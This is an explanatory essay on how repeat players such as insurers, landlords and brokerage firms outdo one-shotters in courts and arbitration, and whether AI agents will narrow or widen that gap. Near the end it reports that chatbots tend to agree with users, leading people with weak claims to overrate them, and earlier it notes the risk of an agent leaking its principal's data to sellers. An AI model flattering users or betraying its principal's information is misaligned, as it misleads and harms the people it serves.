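# Repeat-player advantage when companies and individuals both use AI agents

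## What is a repeat player, and what does it mean for both sides to use AI agents?

Repeat-player advantage is the edge a party gets from handling the same kind of dealing many times, against someone who does so once or rarely. For example, an insurer settles thousands of claims a year, while a policyholder may bring one in a decade. The idea comes from research on courts, mainly Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay on how the American legal system tends to favour people and organisations that already have wealth and power. It also applies to landlords and tenants, employers and job applicants, and phone companies and their subscribers. AI agents are systems that search, negotiate, file or accept terms on someone's behalf. By late 2026 both sides had begun to hand them some of this work, and people disagree about who gains from it.

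### A contract renewal

Suppose a customer's internet contract is up for renewal. The company would accept as little as $40 a month to keep the account, and the customer would pay up to $60. Neither knows the other's limit, and each uses an AI agent to negotiate the price.

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. Here, the principals are the customer and the company. Each agent also has an agent provider, the company that supplies the agent and decides how to train it and how to charge for it. For example, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with a free version, in September 2026. A deal between two principals can therefore involve four parties, or three if the same provider supplies both agents.

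Legal responsibility for what an agent does tends to stay with the person or company it acts for. xAI's Grok Bot phones businesses for paying subscribers, and its terms make the subscriber responsible for the call, including compliance with recording and robocall laws (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*, 2026). A US appeals court reasoned similarly in August 2026, when Amazon was trying to keep out a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can shop on Amazon for its user. The court reasoned that the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Candelon, Andres and Manchon, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, 2026). The underlying case continues.

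The $40 and $60 are reservation prices, the worst prices at which the company and the customer, respectively, would still accept a deal. The $20 a month between them is the surplus that the deal divides. At a price of p dollars, the customer gains 60 − p and the company gains p − 40, which always add up to 20. The customer gets $15 of the surplus at a price of $45, but only $2 at a price of $58.

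If the agents fail to agree, neither side gets any of the $20 surplus, and each is left with its outside option, which is whatever it gets without a deal. The customer's may be a rival's offer, minus the bother of switching. The company loses the account and has to pay to find a new subscriber. These outside options determine each side's reservation price. For example, a customer who finds a rival plan as good as this one at $50 will no longer pay $60 here, and the surplus shrinks to $10.

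Unlike the customer, the company handles many renewals like this one. Suppose it has 100,000 a year. An extra dollar a month from each is worth $1.2 million a year, which pays for a good deal of staff, testing and software. The same dollar a month is worth $12 a year to the customer, who could easily lose more than $12 worth of time on hold.

### Galanter's two kinds of party

Galanter sorted parties by how often they go to court. One-shotters "have only occasional recourse to the courts", while repeat players "are engaged in many similar litigations over time". His examples of one-shotters were a spouse in a divorce case, a person with an injury claim after a car accident and a defendant in a criminal trial. His examples of repeat players were insurance companies, finance companies and prosecutors.

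He then narrowed the definition beyond frequency. His ideal repeat player has had many similar cases and expects more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its interests over the long run. A one-shotter's claims are either too large relative to its size or too small relative to the cost of enforcing them, so it cannot manage them "routinely and rationally". An accident victim whose future income depends on one award has the first problem. A shopper whose grocer sells less than the stated weight has the second, as does the internet customer, since a few dollars a month rarely justifies an afternoon of arguing.

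The internet customer is not purely a one-shotter, since the contract will come up for renewal. Galanter described a continuum from one-shotters to repeat players, and noted that taxpayers and welfare clients fall somewhere in between, because a tax bill comes every year and a welfare cheque every month. They lack the means to manage these dealings as a series. A customer who renews every year or two is in much the same position, facing a company that handles renewals every day.

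A repeat player also doesn't have to sue anyone. The term covers parties who make or resist claims by any route, and Galanter suggested that the most successful of them may be those whose opponents give up. Letting a contract renew at the list price would count as giving up. Disputes that reach court are usually between a repeat player and a one-shotter, and the repeat player has usually brought the case. In a survey of four small-town California small claims courts that Galanter cited, individuals made up 16% of the plaintiffs and more than 93% of the defendants. Galanter also listed nine advantages of the repeat player's position, the first being that it writes the form contract.

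### Wealth, repetition and representation

Galanter wrote that most American repeat players are larger and richer than most one-shotters, but he warned against treating "repeat player" as another term for the rich, because the two categories only overlap. A wealthy criminal defendant, for example, is a one-shotter. A homeless alcoholic who repeatedly comes before the court is a repeat player of a sort, but has too few resources to benefit from the experience.

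Being a repeat player is different from having money or a good lawyer. A wealthy person going through a first divorce can hire a lawyer who handles divorces every week. But that person hopes never to divorce again, and cares about the house and the children, not about how courts will decide other people's divorces next year. A tenant with a legal aid lawyer also has skilled help and is new to court, but is poor. A small debt buyer, a firm that buys unpaid consumer debts at a discount and sues to collect them, may have very little capital. But if it files thousands of nearly identical suits, it can learn which paperwork satisfies which judge, and losing any one suit matters little to it.

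An organisation that beats an individual may have won because it was rich, had done this before or had a better lawyer, and research has trouble separating these causes. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, notes that much of the research uses individuals as a stand-in for one-shotters and organisations as a stand-in for repeat players. He thinks this is justified because few individuals have enough similar cases to plan across them, but he concedes that researchers mostly lack data more detailed than the type of party. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a more sceptical comment in the same journal symposium, argued that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation.

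The distinction matters because an agent supplies some of these things and not others. It can give the internet customer something like a skilled representative, at low cost and able to stay on the phone for as long as the call takes. It does not make the customer rich, and if it bargains over only one renewal, it does not give the customer a long series of renewals to plan across. How much agents can do for individuals therefore depends on which of the three was producing the advantage.

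### Who uses agents now

The renewal can go four ways, depending on which sides use an AI agent. When neither does, the customer phones a clerk who has some authority to offer discounts. The clerk handles these calls all day and works from the company's script, so the repeat player has an advantage over the one-shotter even without AI.

Company AI agents already routinely deal with people who have no agent of their own. Kartik Sheth of Deutsche Telekom told Dina (2026), in *'It's goosebumps'*, that AI agents are replacing the company's phone menus and handling a larger share of calls without a human every month. The practice is common enough that California will regulate it. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to transfer a customer from the chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).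 Some company agents also bargain. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to make more binding deals with suppliers than any human team could manage. Suppliers are businesses, but a small one facing Walmart's negotiator is somewhat like the customer on the phone.

Personal agents that deal with company staff are newer, and most of the evidence on them is anecdotal. The best-documented case is in NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, let Muse read his email. It found that a shop had cut the price of some shirts he had just bought. When customer service refused him a price match, Muse suggested wording to request a one-time exception, which got him $54.11 back. Later it phoned to cancel one subscription and negotiated another down, saving him about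 $500 a year. In CBS News's *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a San Francisco executive coach said an agent had recovered $250 by returning purchases she would not otherwise have returned. Such articles are less likely to include people whose agents got them nothing.

Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half. It says shopping is the most common use, but that doesn't show how many users have let the agent bargain for them.

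Shopping also has the best counts of agent use. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which reports live figures from a fraud-prevention company's merchant network, put agents' orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season, though that level was close to zero. Muse, Grok and ChatGPT accounted for nine in ten of these orders in the week to 29 November. 虎嗅网's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese business news article, puts agents' share at 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of their value. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150, a share roughly 25 times smaller.

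These numbers do not fit together well. Forter's average agent order was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, so a 0.4% share of orders should be nearly 0.9% of the value, not 0.2%. The figures probably come from different sets of stores. Still, every estimate is below 1%, which is consistent with people's reluctance to let AI complete a purchase. According to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them.

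Even the orders that agents do place provide little evidence about bargaining. Forter found that 80% of them went through the store's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would, and most web shops set a fixed price. An agent can help there by comparing more shops, but it has no surplus to bargain over with the seller, unlike in the renewal.

Sometimes both sides use agents. When Grok Bot phones a company, for example, the company's AI may well answer. Nobody seems to have a good count of how often this happens. The closest evidence is a survey by NiCE, which sells customer service software. Lagonsin (2026), in *Personal AI agents now contact customer service teams*, reports that six in ten of its 118 respondents, from just over 70 organisations, already deal with agents that contact them on behalf of consumers or partners. The sample is small, NiCE has an interest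 in the result, and the question doesn't separate consumers from business partners. The survey also doesn't show how often another agent answers. Most of what researchers know about agents that bargain with each other comes from experiments, such as the price negotiations over real consumer products in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025).

Company agents are ahead in daily use, but personal agents are growing very fast from a very small base. This pattern fits both forecasts of where the trend will lead.

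Optimists expect agents to give individuals the time and expertise that only organisations used to have. *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* (Loupia, 2026) describes insurers and telecoms companies that profited from passive customers and now face a negotiator that never tires. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that competition could also put pressure on prices, because agents may search with less effort and have more information about what is on offer. Agents may also ask better questions before buying. In an example from *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), an agent asks a caterer, or the caterer's own agent, whether a menu can suit a guest whose diet the listing does not mention.

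The gloomier forecast is that agents will multiply organisations' existing advantages in data, scale and long experience of the same dealing. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls them "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", which means setting each person's price from data about that person. An agent that has read its principal's email and bank statements could help a seller guess the $60, if the agent provider let that information out. The internet contract renews at something nearer $40 if the hopeful forecast is right, and close to $60 if the gloomy one is. Even at the higher price, the customer may still feel that the agent did well.

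## Why do repeat players do better in court and in arbitration?

Galanter offered his nine advantages as conjectures, based on other people's studies of insurers, landlords, car makers and courts. Some come from knowledge and cheap labour, which an AI agent could supply to anyone, but others depend on having thousands of cases.

### What an agent could copy

The repeat player gets to design the deal. A landlord company that has seen hundreds of tenants move out knows to ask for a deposit, so it already holds the money when a dispute over damage begins. Galanter thought this mattered a lot in overloaded courts, where delay helps whoever has the money. A tenant's agent can read the lease in seconds and point out the worst clauses, but the landlord doesn't have to change them. Shopping around may not help either. According to *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025),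 all American brokerage firms make customers agree to take disputes to private arbitration, so an agent that objected to that clause would have no other broker to suggest.

Expertise is much easier to copy. An insurer employs adjusters, who negotiate injury claims all day and cost less than lawyers. It already has the forms and routine in place, so each additional case costs it little. The injured person traditionally had to manage alone or pay a professional. An agent can find the deadline, fill in the form and draft the letter for almost nothing. Of the nine advantages, agents will probably do most to even out this one.

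Familiarity with officials is harder for an agent to provide. Galanter cited the political scientist Herbert Jacob's description of a court clerk who handled garnishment, which takes a debt out of someone's wages. The clerk scheduled one or two of the big creditors each day, got to know them, and tended to believe them over a debtor he had never met. An agent can tidy a debtor's paperwork, but the clerk still won't know the debtor.

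A repeat player also has a reputation to protect. When it threatens to go to trial, it has reason to follow through even at a loss, because future opponents may hear whether it did. A one-shotter's threats are usually less convincing, though Galanter notes in a footnote that someone who will never deal with the company again can act aggressively without fear of reprisal, and may gain from seeming a little irrational. AI agents could make a customer's threats more credible, because the company has more reason to believe that the customer will file a claim if filing takes one tap.

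Repeat players can also take risks more easily than individuals can. Suppose a woman hurt in a car crash has a 50% chance of winning $50,000 at trial, and the insurer offers her $18,000 now. A trial would bring her $25,000 on average, but she might get nothing and she has rent to pay, so she takes the offer. The insurer handles many claims, so its wins and losses average out. If it has 1,000 claims like hers and everyone settles as she did, it pays $18 million instead of about $25 million, before legal costs. Her AI agent can tell her what the claim is worth on average, which may get her a better offer, but losing at trial would still be just as hard on her.

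The repeat-player advantage may reverse for small claims. Galanter noted studies in which car insurers overpaid small injury claims and underpaid large ones, perhaps because fighting a small claim cost more than paying it. If AI agents make small claims cheap to fight, companies could stop overpaying them.

Repeat players also lobby for favourable laws, and they can tell which laws will make a difference in practice and spend money on getting those applied. A customer's agent could write to a legislator, but a customer who will use a law only once has little reason to ask it to. An agent could help more with using laws that already exist. When Detroit tenants gained new defences against eviction, such as the landlord's failure to make repairs, they raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97%. The researchers thought many more tenants had a valid defence,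 which an agent would know about and could raise. Collecting the money after a win can still be difficult. In a New York survey that Galanter cited, almost a third of consumers who won in small claims court were unable to collect, and the officers responsible for collecting often refused such small jobs or treated them as a nuisance.

### Playing for rules

Galanter's essay is best known for the remaining advantage, which he called playing for rules. A repeat player can choose which disputes to fight and which to settle according to their effect on future cases, and can accept a worse result in one case to get a better rule for later ones.

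Suppose a phone company has charged 10,000 departing customers a $100 fee each, and the law is unclear on whether the fee is allowed. A customer who sues over it has $100 at stake, but if a higher court rules against the fee, the company could owe all 10,000 customers a refund, $1 million in total.

Suppose that without any ruling, the company expects to refund about half of the 10,000 customers, at a cost of $500,000. Two customers sue. Ana has a 60% chance of winning, because the company's own salesman told her there was no fee. If the company fights her, its expected bill is 60% of $1 million, or $600,000, which is more than it expects to pay without a ruling. So it gives her the $100, or $1,000 if she holds out, and asks her to keep quiet about it. Ben has only a 20% chance, because he signed a page that stated the fee in large type. Fighting him lowers the company's expected bill to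 $200,000, so it could spend almost $300,000 on lawyers to contest his $100 fee and still expect to save money.

Ana made a reasonable choice, because she has her money now instead of a 60% chance of getting it in a year or two. But the court hears only Ben's case, so the other 9,998 customers have lost their best chance of a favourable ruling.

Galanter took his real example from the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who studied lawsuits by American car dealers against manufacturers under a law requiring good faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 on lawyers to fight a case it could have settled for $10,000. Manufacturers settled the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fought and appealed the others, which produced a series of precedents that suited them.

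Not every company does this all the time. Galanter pointed out that only a small fraction of lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule is. The method also works best when settlements stay private. He had heard that in car-injury cases, where claimants' lawyers share information, a settlement can serve as a kind of precedent. Organisations also don't always follow their long-term interest. An insurance manager may take a large claim to trial because approving a large settlement would be bad for the manager's career.

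Ana's agent could warn her that the company is probably buying her off, and push for more than $100. But it would fail Ana if it turned down a good offer to seek a ruling that would help other customers. Human lawyers have long had this problem. In Galanter's account, professional ethics stopped a lawyer for one-shotters from sacrificing one client's case to protect other clients, while a company's lawyer could advise the company to sacrifice one of its cases to protect the rest. An agent with a duty of loyalty to its user would face the same limit, unless the users had agreed to act together.

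### What the court records show

Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, tested part of the theory. They took a random sample of 5,904 decisions issued by sixteen state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970, had law students read each one, and compared how stronger and weaker parties fared.

A simple count of wins would be misleading, because appeal courts usually uphold the lower court's decision. These courts did so in about 60% of cases, so the party that appealed was more likely to lose. The researchers therefore used net advantage, which is the share of appeals that one kind of party wins minus the share that its opponents win when they appeal against it. If businesses win 40% of their appeals against individuals, and individuals win 30% of theirs against businesses, businesses have a net advantage of 10 percentage points.

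The stronger side's advantage averaged about 5 points, which Wheeler and colleagues called "rather small". *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole 1999) adds that it was below 5 or 6 points on many of their measures. But the advantage recurred across types of case, periods and kinds of legal representation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Federal courts gave more dramatic results. Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan studied the 1986 decisions of three federal appeals circuits and published their findings in 1992. Governments won about four times as often as individuals. Businesses had a net advantage of almost 20 points over individuals, but trailed the federal government by more than 40. The two then extended the work with a third researcher to published decisions from every circuit between 1925 and 1988. Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out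 Ahead over Time?*, report that the pattern held throughout those 64 years, even after they allowed for the politics of the judges. They also collected earlier results from several courts:

| Court | National government | Large businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | no figure | +6.4 | −1.5 |
| US Courts of Appeals, three circuits, 1986 | +45.1 | +5.9 | −18.2 |
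| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 | −19.3 | −17.4 |
| Supreme Court of Canada | +20.4 | +15.0 | −9.6 |
| Supreme Court of the Philippines, 1961–1986 | −10.8 (all levels of government) | about −9 (all businesses) | +13.7 |

*Net advantage in percentage points, against all opponents.*

Top courts are the main exceptions. In the Philippines' top court, individuals did better than either businesses or governments. In the US Supreme Court, large businesses did about as badly as individuals. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler and Songer, 1992) found that parties with more resources or experience had no consistent advantage in the US Supreme Court. Success depended more on who sat on the court, with poor people doing better when it was liberal and businesses doing better when it was conservative.

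The largest gaps in win rates are between governments and everyone else, so they are mostly irrelevant to a customer facing a company. *A Classic at 25*, by the law professor Richard Lempert, makes this point with figures from the 64-year study. The federal government won 51.3% of the appeals it brought, state and local governments 45.5%, businesses 30.8% and individuals 26.1%. Businesses and individuals differed by less than 5 points, and even that comparison is rough, since businesses may more often have faced governments or other businesses.

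Governments might win for reasons that have little to do with repetition. Judges may trust them more, or share their view of the public interest. Government lawyers also have more cases than they can appeal and nothing to gain from appealing weak ones, whereas private lawyers usually earn the same fee whether they win or lose. Lempert concluded that experience probably matters mainly when combined with wealth and power. He also suspected that companies get more for their money from lobbying than from lawsuits meant to set precedent.

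Only one study in the 1999 symposium measured how often each party had been in disputes. It found no consistent effect on how Russian firms handled disagreements, but it did not examine whether they won. Later work by Songer and Bowie looked further into the causes, combining case data with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that repeat players hire better lawyers, and that those lawyers independently contribute to their success.

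Epp read the same research more favourably. He considered the relative success of organisations over individuals one of the most consistent findings in the field, and thought individuals could narrow the gap by organising. Both readings fit the numbers. Companies do seem to have a modest edge over individuals on appeal, but these studies can't show how much of it comes from having litigated before.

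### The cases that settle

There is a more basic objection. Settled cases never reach the data, and playing for rules means settling the cases one expects to lose.

Suppose a company faces 1,000 claims and would lose 500 of them at trial. It settles 400 of those 500 and takes the other 600 claims to judgment, where it wins 500, or 83%. Someone who counted only judgments would think the company's record was much stronger than it is, because it has paid out on half of all the claims.

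A defender of Galanter can reply that he predicted this. His repeat player cares about the rules that courts make, and will pay a few claimants to keep cases that could set bad precedents away from judges. On that view, the win rate is the wrong measure. Lempert accepted this reading of the theory but pointed out that nobody had tested it. A company could win most appeals and gain little from them, while a few victories by individuals changed the law.

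Missing settlements may also hide an advantage. If the 400 claimants in the example settled for 30 cents on the dollar because they couldn't afford to wait, the company did even better than its verdicts suggest. The data also leave out people who never filed a claim. To tell whether verdicts overstate or understate the advantage, researchers would need the settlement terms, which companies have strong reasons to keep private.

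Winning in court can also be worth less than it looks. Businesses that sue over debts in small claims courts usually win, often because the debtor doesn't turn up, but then struggle to collect. Lempert cited a 1984 study by Neil Vidmar that counted a business as the winner only if it got at least half of what it asked for. By that measure, businesses had no advantage over individuals. How well a business did also depends on how many of its claims were valid. A lender that wins 90% of its cases hasn't done especially well if 95% of the debts were real.

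### Arbitration and the power to choose the judge

In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute and issues a binding ruling, with very little room for appeal. Many American consumers and employees now usually have to resolve disputes this way because companies write arbitration into their contracts. The American Arbitration Association alone oversaw 68,000 consumer cases in 2020, about five times the number of consumer protection lawsuits filed that year, by Egan and colleagues' count. An arbitrator's ruling generally doesn't bind the next arbitrator, so a company has less to gain from using one case to shape the rules for later ones. But the two sides usually have a say in who decides, and arbitrators earn a fee only when someone picks them.

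Lisa Bingham described a "repeat player effect" in *Employment Arbitration* (1997). In her sample of awards from the early 1990s, employees won something in about 71% of cases against employers that appeared once, but in only about 16% against those that appeared more than once. The sample had few repeat employers. Many of the employees who faced them were ordinary staff relying on a personnel handbook, while executives with individually negotiated contracts, who may have had stronger claims, more often faced one-time employers.

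Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) covered 3,945 cases from 2003 to 2007, of which 1,213 ended in an award. Employees won 21.4% of those, with a median award of $36,500. They won less often, and received less, against employers with several cases. They also did worse when the same arbitrator had handled more than one case for the same employer. David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher found something similar for consumers in *After the Revolution* (2015), a study of nearly 5,000 filings. The companies that arbitrated most often won more and paid less, including some that arbitrated often only because law firms filed many individual claims against them.

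These results could mean that arbitrators favour companies that might hire them again. They could also mean that companies know the arbitrators better and keep the generous ones off their cases, or that experienced companies settle strong claims early, so that mostly weak ones reach a hearing. Colvin's result about repeated pairings looks like bias, but a company that keeps blocking all the other arbitrators would also see the same few repeatedly.

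### How striking names works

Suppose an investor has a claim against a brokerage firm, and the five possible arbitrators would award $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. Each side may strike two of them. The firm keeps records on arbitrators, so it strikes the two who would award the most. The remaining three would award $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000.

An investor who knows nothing about the three remaining arbitrators strikes two at random, so the expected award is (20 + 40 + 60) ÷ 3 = 40. An informed investor strikes the arbitrators who would award 20 and 40, and gets 60. That is also the average award across all five arbitrators, so the two sides' strikes cancel out when both know the arbitrators. If only the firm knows them, the investor's expected award falls by a third, from 60 to 40, even if every arbitrator is honest.

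FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, runs the arbitrations between brokers and their customers. Under the rules it adopted in 2007, a computer drew lists of ten names at random, and each side could strike up to four names per list and then rank the rest. Because the draw was random, generous and stingy arbitrators were equally likely to appear on a list.

Egan and colleagues studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first estimated how generous each arbitrator was, accounting for the allegations, the broker's record, the place and the year. An arbitrator one standard deviation less generous than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

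Full lists of candidates were available for 536 disputes. In those disputes, an arbitrator with below-average awards was roughly 50% more likely to get the case than one with above-average awards. This is better evidence than a win rate because it compares arbitrators listed for the same case. Earlier settlements can't explain why arbitrators who award less were chosen more often, though firms may well have settled their worst cases beforehand.

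The 2007 rules provide another check because they limited how many names each side could strike, which had previously been unlimited. Afterward, the firms' advantage in selection fell by more than half, and awards rose by about 5 percentage points.

The evidence that firms learn from repetition is weaker. Firms with above-average experience got only modestly friendlier arbitrators than other firms did. The study shows more clearly that firms know more than their customers, though some customers made up part of the difference by hiring a specialist lawyer.

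Arbitrators may also adapt. In the example, the one who would award 80 never gets work. Suppose she lowers her award to 55. The firm now strikes the 60 and the 100, leaving 20, 40 and 55, so she has a one-in-three chance of a fee if the investor strikes at random. The uninformed investor's expected award drops to about 38, and the informed investor's drops from 60 to 55. The arbitrator who would award 60 now has a reason to lower that award too.

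Egan and colleagues modeled this process and estimated that, compared with assigning arbitrators at random, it lowers awards by about 8 percentage points of the sum claimed, or $60,000 in an average case. About 60% of that reduction comes from firms striking arbitrators more effectively, and the other 40% from arbitrators leaning towards firms. The 40% figure is less certain because nobody can observe what arbitrators would have awarded if they hadn't been thinking about getting their next job. The economists inferred it by assuming that arbitrators weigh their fees against their own sense of fairness, and used the 2007 change to estimate how much the fees matter to them.

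In the same model, raising the number of strikes from four to six while keeping the list at ten would cut the average award by 6 percentage points. If customers were as well informed as firms, the extra strikes would instead move awards towards the middle.

An agent looks well suited to choosing whom to strike, because FINRA publishes its awards online and software can easily compare thousands of them. In the example with five arbitrators, choosing well would raise the investor's expected award from 40 to 60. But if only one investor had a good agent, arbitrators who had learned to lean towards firms would keep doing so, since disappointing her would lose them hardly any work. They would have a reason to stop only if many customers struck names as skilfully as firms do. An agent using the public record would also have limited information. Only 2,714 of the 4,992 arbitrators in the study appeared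 in more than one case, and a firm's private list can include what its lawyers saw at hearings and in disputes that settled before an award.

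## What changes when the weaker side gets a lawyer, or an AI system?

Experiments with free legal help give some idea of how much a one-shotter gains from expert help, because the researchers chose at random whom to offer a lawyer.

Comparing people who had lawyers with people who didn't is misleading unless the lawyers were assigned at random, because lawyers choose their clients. A legal aid office that takes only tenants with strong defences will have a good record even if its lawyers add nothing. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of earlier studies of lawyers in American civil cases and trusted only two, both randomised.

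### Four trials of free legal help

For *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2001), Carroll Seron and colleagues approached poor tenants waiting in line at New York City's housing court and offered a randomly chosen group a lawyer. Of the tenants with a lawyer, 22% ended up with a judgment against them, compared with 51% of those without. Tenants with a lawyer were also more likely to get repairs or a rent reduction.

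Two later trials in Massachusetts tested whether a little help is nearly as good as a lawyer, which is closer to the question AI raises. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy studied tenants facing eviction in a district court. Everyone got some advice and help with the court's forms, and a lottery decided who was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. Where money was the main issue, tenants offered a lawyer came out ahead by an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

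*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), by the same team, reports a very different result from a housing court. Tenants who weren't offered full representation could use a "lawyer for the day", who helps people at the courthouse without taking on their cases. The offer of full representation made no statistically significant difference to whether tenants kept their homes or to the financial outcome of their cases.

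In the most surprising trial, Harvard Law School students, supervised by experienced lawyers, represented people at hearings over whether they qualified for unemployment benefits. The students had more callers than they could help, so Greiner and Pattanayak used a lottery to decide who would be offered representation. Of the 78 callers who got an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the 129 who did not. A gap that small could easily be chance, and the researchers put the odds at about four to one against an offer truly raising the win rate by 10 percentage points or more.

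The offer of free help from Harvard also slowed cases down. They took about 53 days from the first interview to the decision with an offer, and 37 days without one. The state had wrongly refused to pay roughly a third of the students' clients and would eventually have to pay them. For these clients, the offer probably meant waiting an extra week or two for the money.

### Why a lawyer sometimes makes no difference

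Greiner and Pattanayak suggested several reasons why the students made so little difference. The callers may have been unusually capable, since someone who finds the office, phones it and explains the case to a student can probably explain it to a judge too. The hearings may also have been easy to handle alone, because the judge asks many of the questions. Or the cases may have been straightforward. The trial also measured the effect of an offer of help from one office. The students gave the people they turned away a list of other providers, and anyone who found help there would have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

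Seron's tenants, by contrast, hadn't gone looking for a lawyer. They were standing in a queue, in a court where most landlords had one.

The two eviction trials are harder to reconcile, because the same researchers ran both in the same state. *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, offers some guesses. The lawyer for the day may have been very good. The housing court also had a specialist who led mediation forcefully and a judge who pressed people to settle, so a tenant's own lawyer may not have been able to change the outcome much.

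In *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur analyzed many such studies together and found that lawyers could make an enormous difference. Relatively little of that difference came from deep knowledge of the law. More came from handling procedures that are simple for lawyers but baffling to everyone else, and from getting courts to follow their own rules. For example, a busy judge may not check whether a landlord served eviction papers properly, but has a reason to if the tenant's lawyer is there to object.

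Most of the studies Sandefur combined were not randomised, the same weakness that made Greiner and Pattanayak distrust nearly all the earlier research. But her explanation fits the randomised trials, in which lawyers seem to have mattered least where the judge or mediator was already doing part of their job.

### Which parts of the job an AI system can do

An AI system could do or guide nearly all of the Harvard students' work, including their tactics. The students copied the state's file, asked for the employer's file, researched the law, looked for witnesses, wrote an opening and closing statement, and rehearsed the client for questioning. Sometimes they had the client ask for the employer's file instead, because a letter from Harvard might have prompted the employer to bring a lawyer.

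The hearing itself is harder for an AI system to handle. The students questioned witnesses, introduced documents and objected to testimony. American courts generally let people speak only for themselves or through a licensed lawyer, so an AI system generally can't speak for them. It can tell a tenant that the landlord served the papers wrongly, but she still has to tell the judge, who may be in a hurry. An AI system also has no professional licence to lose if it misleads the court, and it hasn't dealt with the clerk for years.

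Lawyer licensing rules can stop even simple help. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, built software and trained volunteers to help people fill in the state's one-page answer form for debt collection suits. The form lets people raise defences, such as that the collector never served the papers properly. But according to *Re-Regulating UPL in an Age of AI*, this help might break New York's ban on practising law without a licence.

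The district court trial is perhaps the closest of the four to a test of AI. Tenants who got only advice and help with forms kept their homes about half as often as those offered a lawyer. A good AI system offers more help than a single session, since it can also read the landlord's reply and answer questions at any hour. Tenants using one would probably fare somewhere between the two groups, but we can't tell where from this trial.

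### Lawsuits without lawyers since ChatGPT

Many more Americans have sued without a lawyer since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *The New Pro Se*, a July 2026 study, Cohen-Sasson counted about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers brought 11.3% of the cases before ChatGPT, a share that had been almost flat for years, and 16.9% after. By the last quarter in the data, their share had reached 22.3%.

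The timing alone doesn't show that AI was the cause, so Cohen-Sasson also examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from civil rights cases and a mix of other cases brought under statutes. A program scored each complaint for three traits of AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so the increase in high scores is the useful number. Among complaints that didn't use a court template, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points.

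The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with about 6 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and more of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% of their judgments, and the others won 8.4%. The 6.4% represents only three wins out of 47, too few to show whether AI helped or hurt.

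Cohen-Sasson considers a few explanations. Chatbots are good at producing citations, but a federal judge first wants a plausible account of what happened to this particular person. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases that nobody would have bothered to file before. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a poor claim may come to think it is a good one. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* said they see this in clients too, and that it makes cases harder to settle. These lawyers may be biased, because the same clients were also second-guessing them.

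The study could easily miss people who use AI well. It probably would not flag someone who asked an AI system to explain the law and check the deadlines, then wrote the complaint herself. Its count of wins also leaves out settlements, as the older court studies did.

More filings can help people even if the win rate stays the same. If 50 out of 1,000 people who sue win, then 75 out of 1,500 similar people would win. The other 1,425 would not, and some of them may have paid a filing fee because a chatbot encouraged them to sue. But 25 more people would win, and some plaintiffs may value being heard even if they don't.

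### Complaints about banks and lenders

AI has done better in complaints to financial companies. Americans can send these complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that forwards them to the company and publishes many of them. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (2026), Shin, Kim and Shin studied 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024. By March 2024, their detection software marked 9.8% of new complaints as very likely AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used a different method and estimated the share at 17.7% by August 2024.

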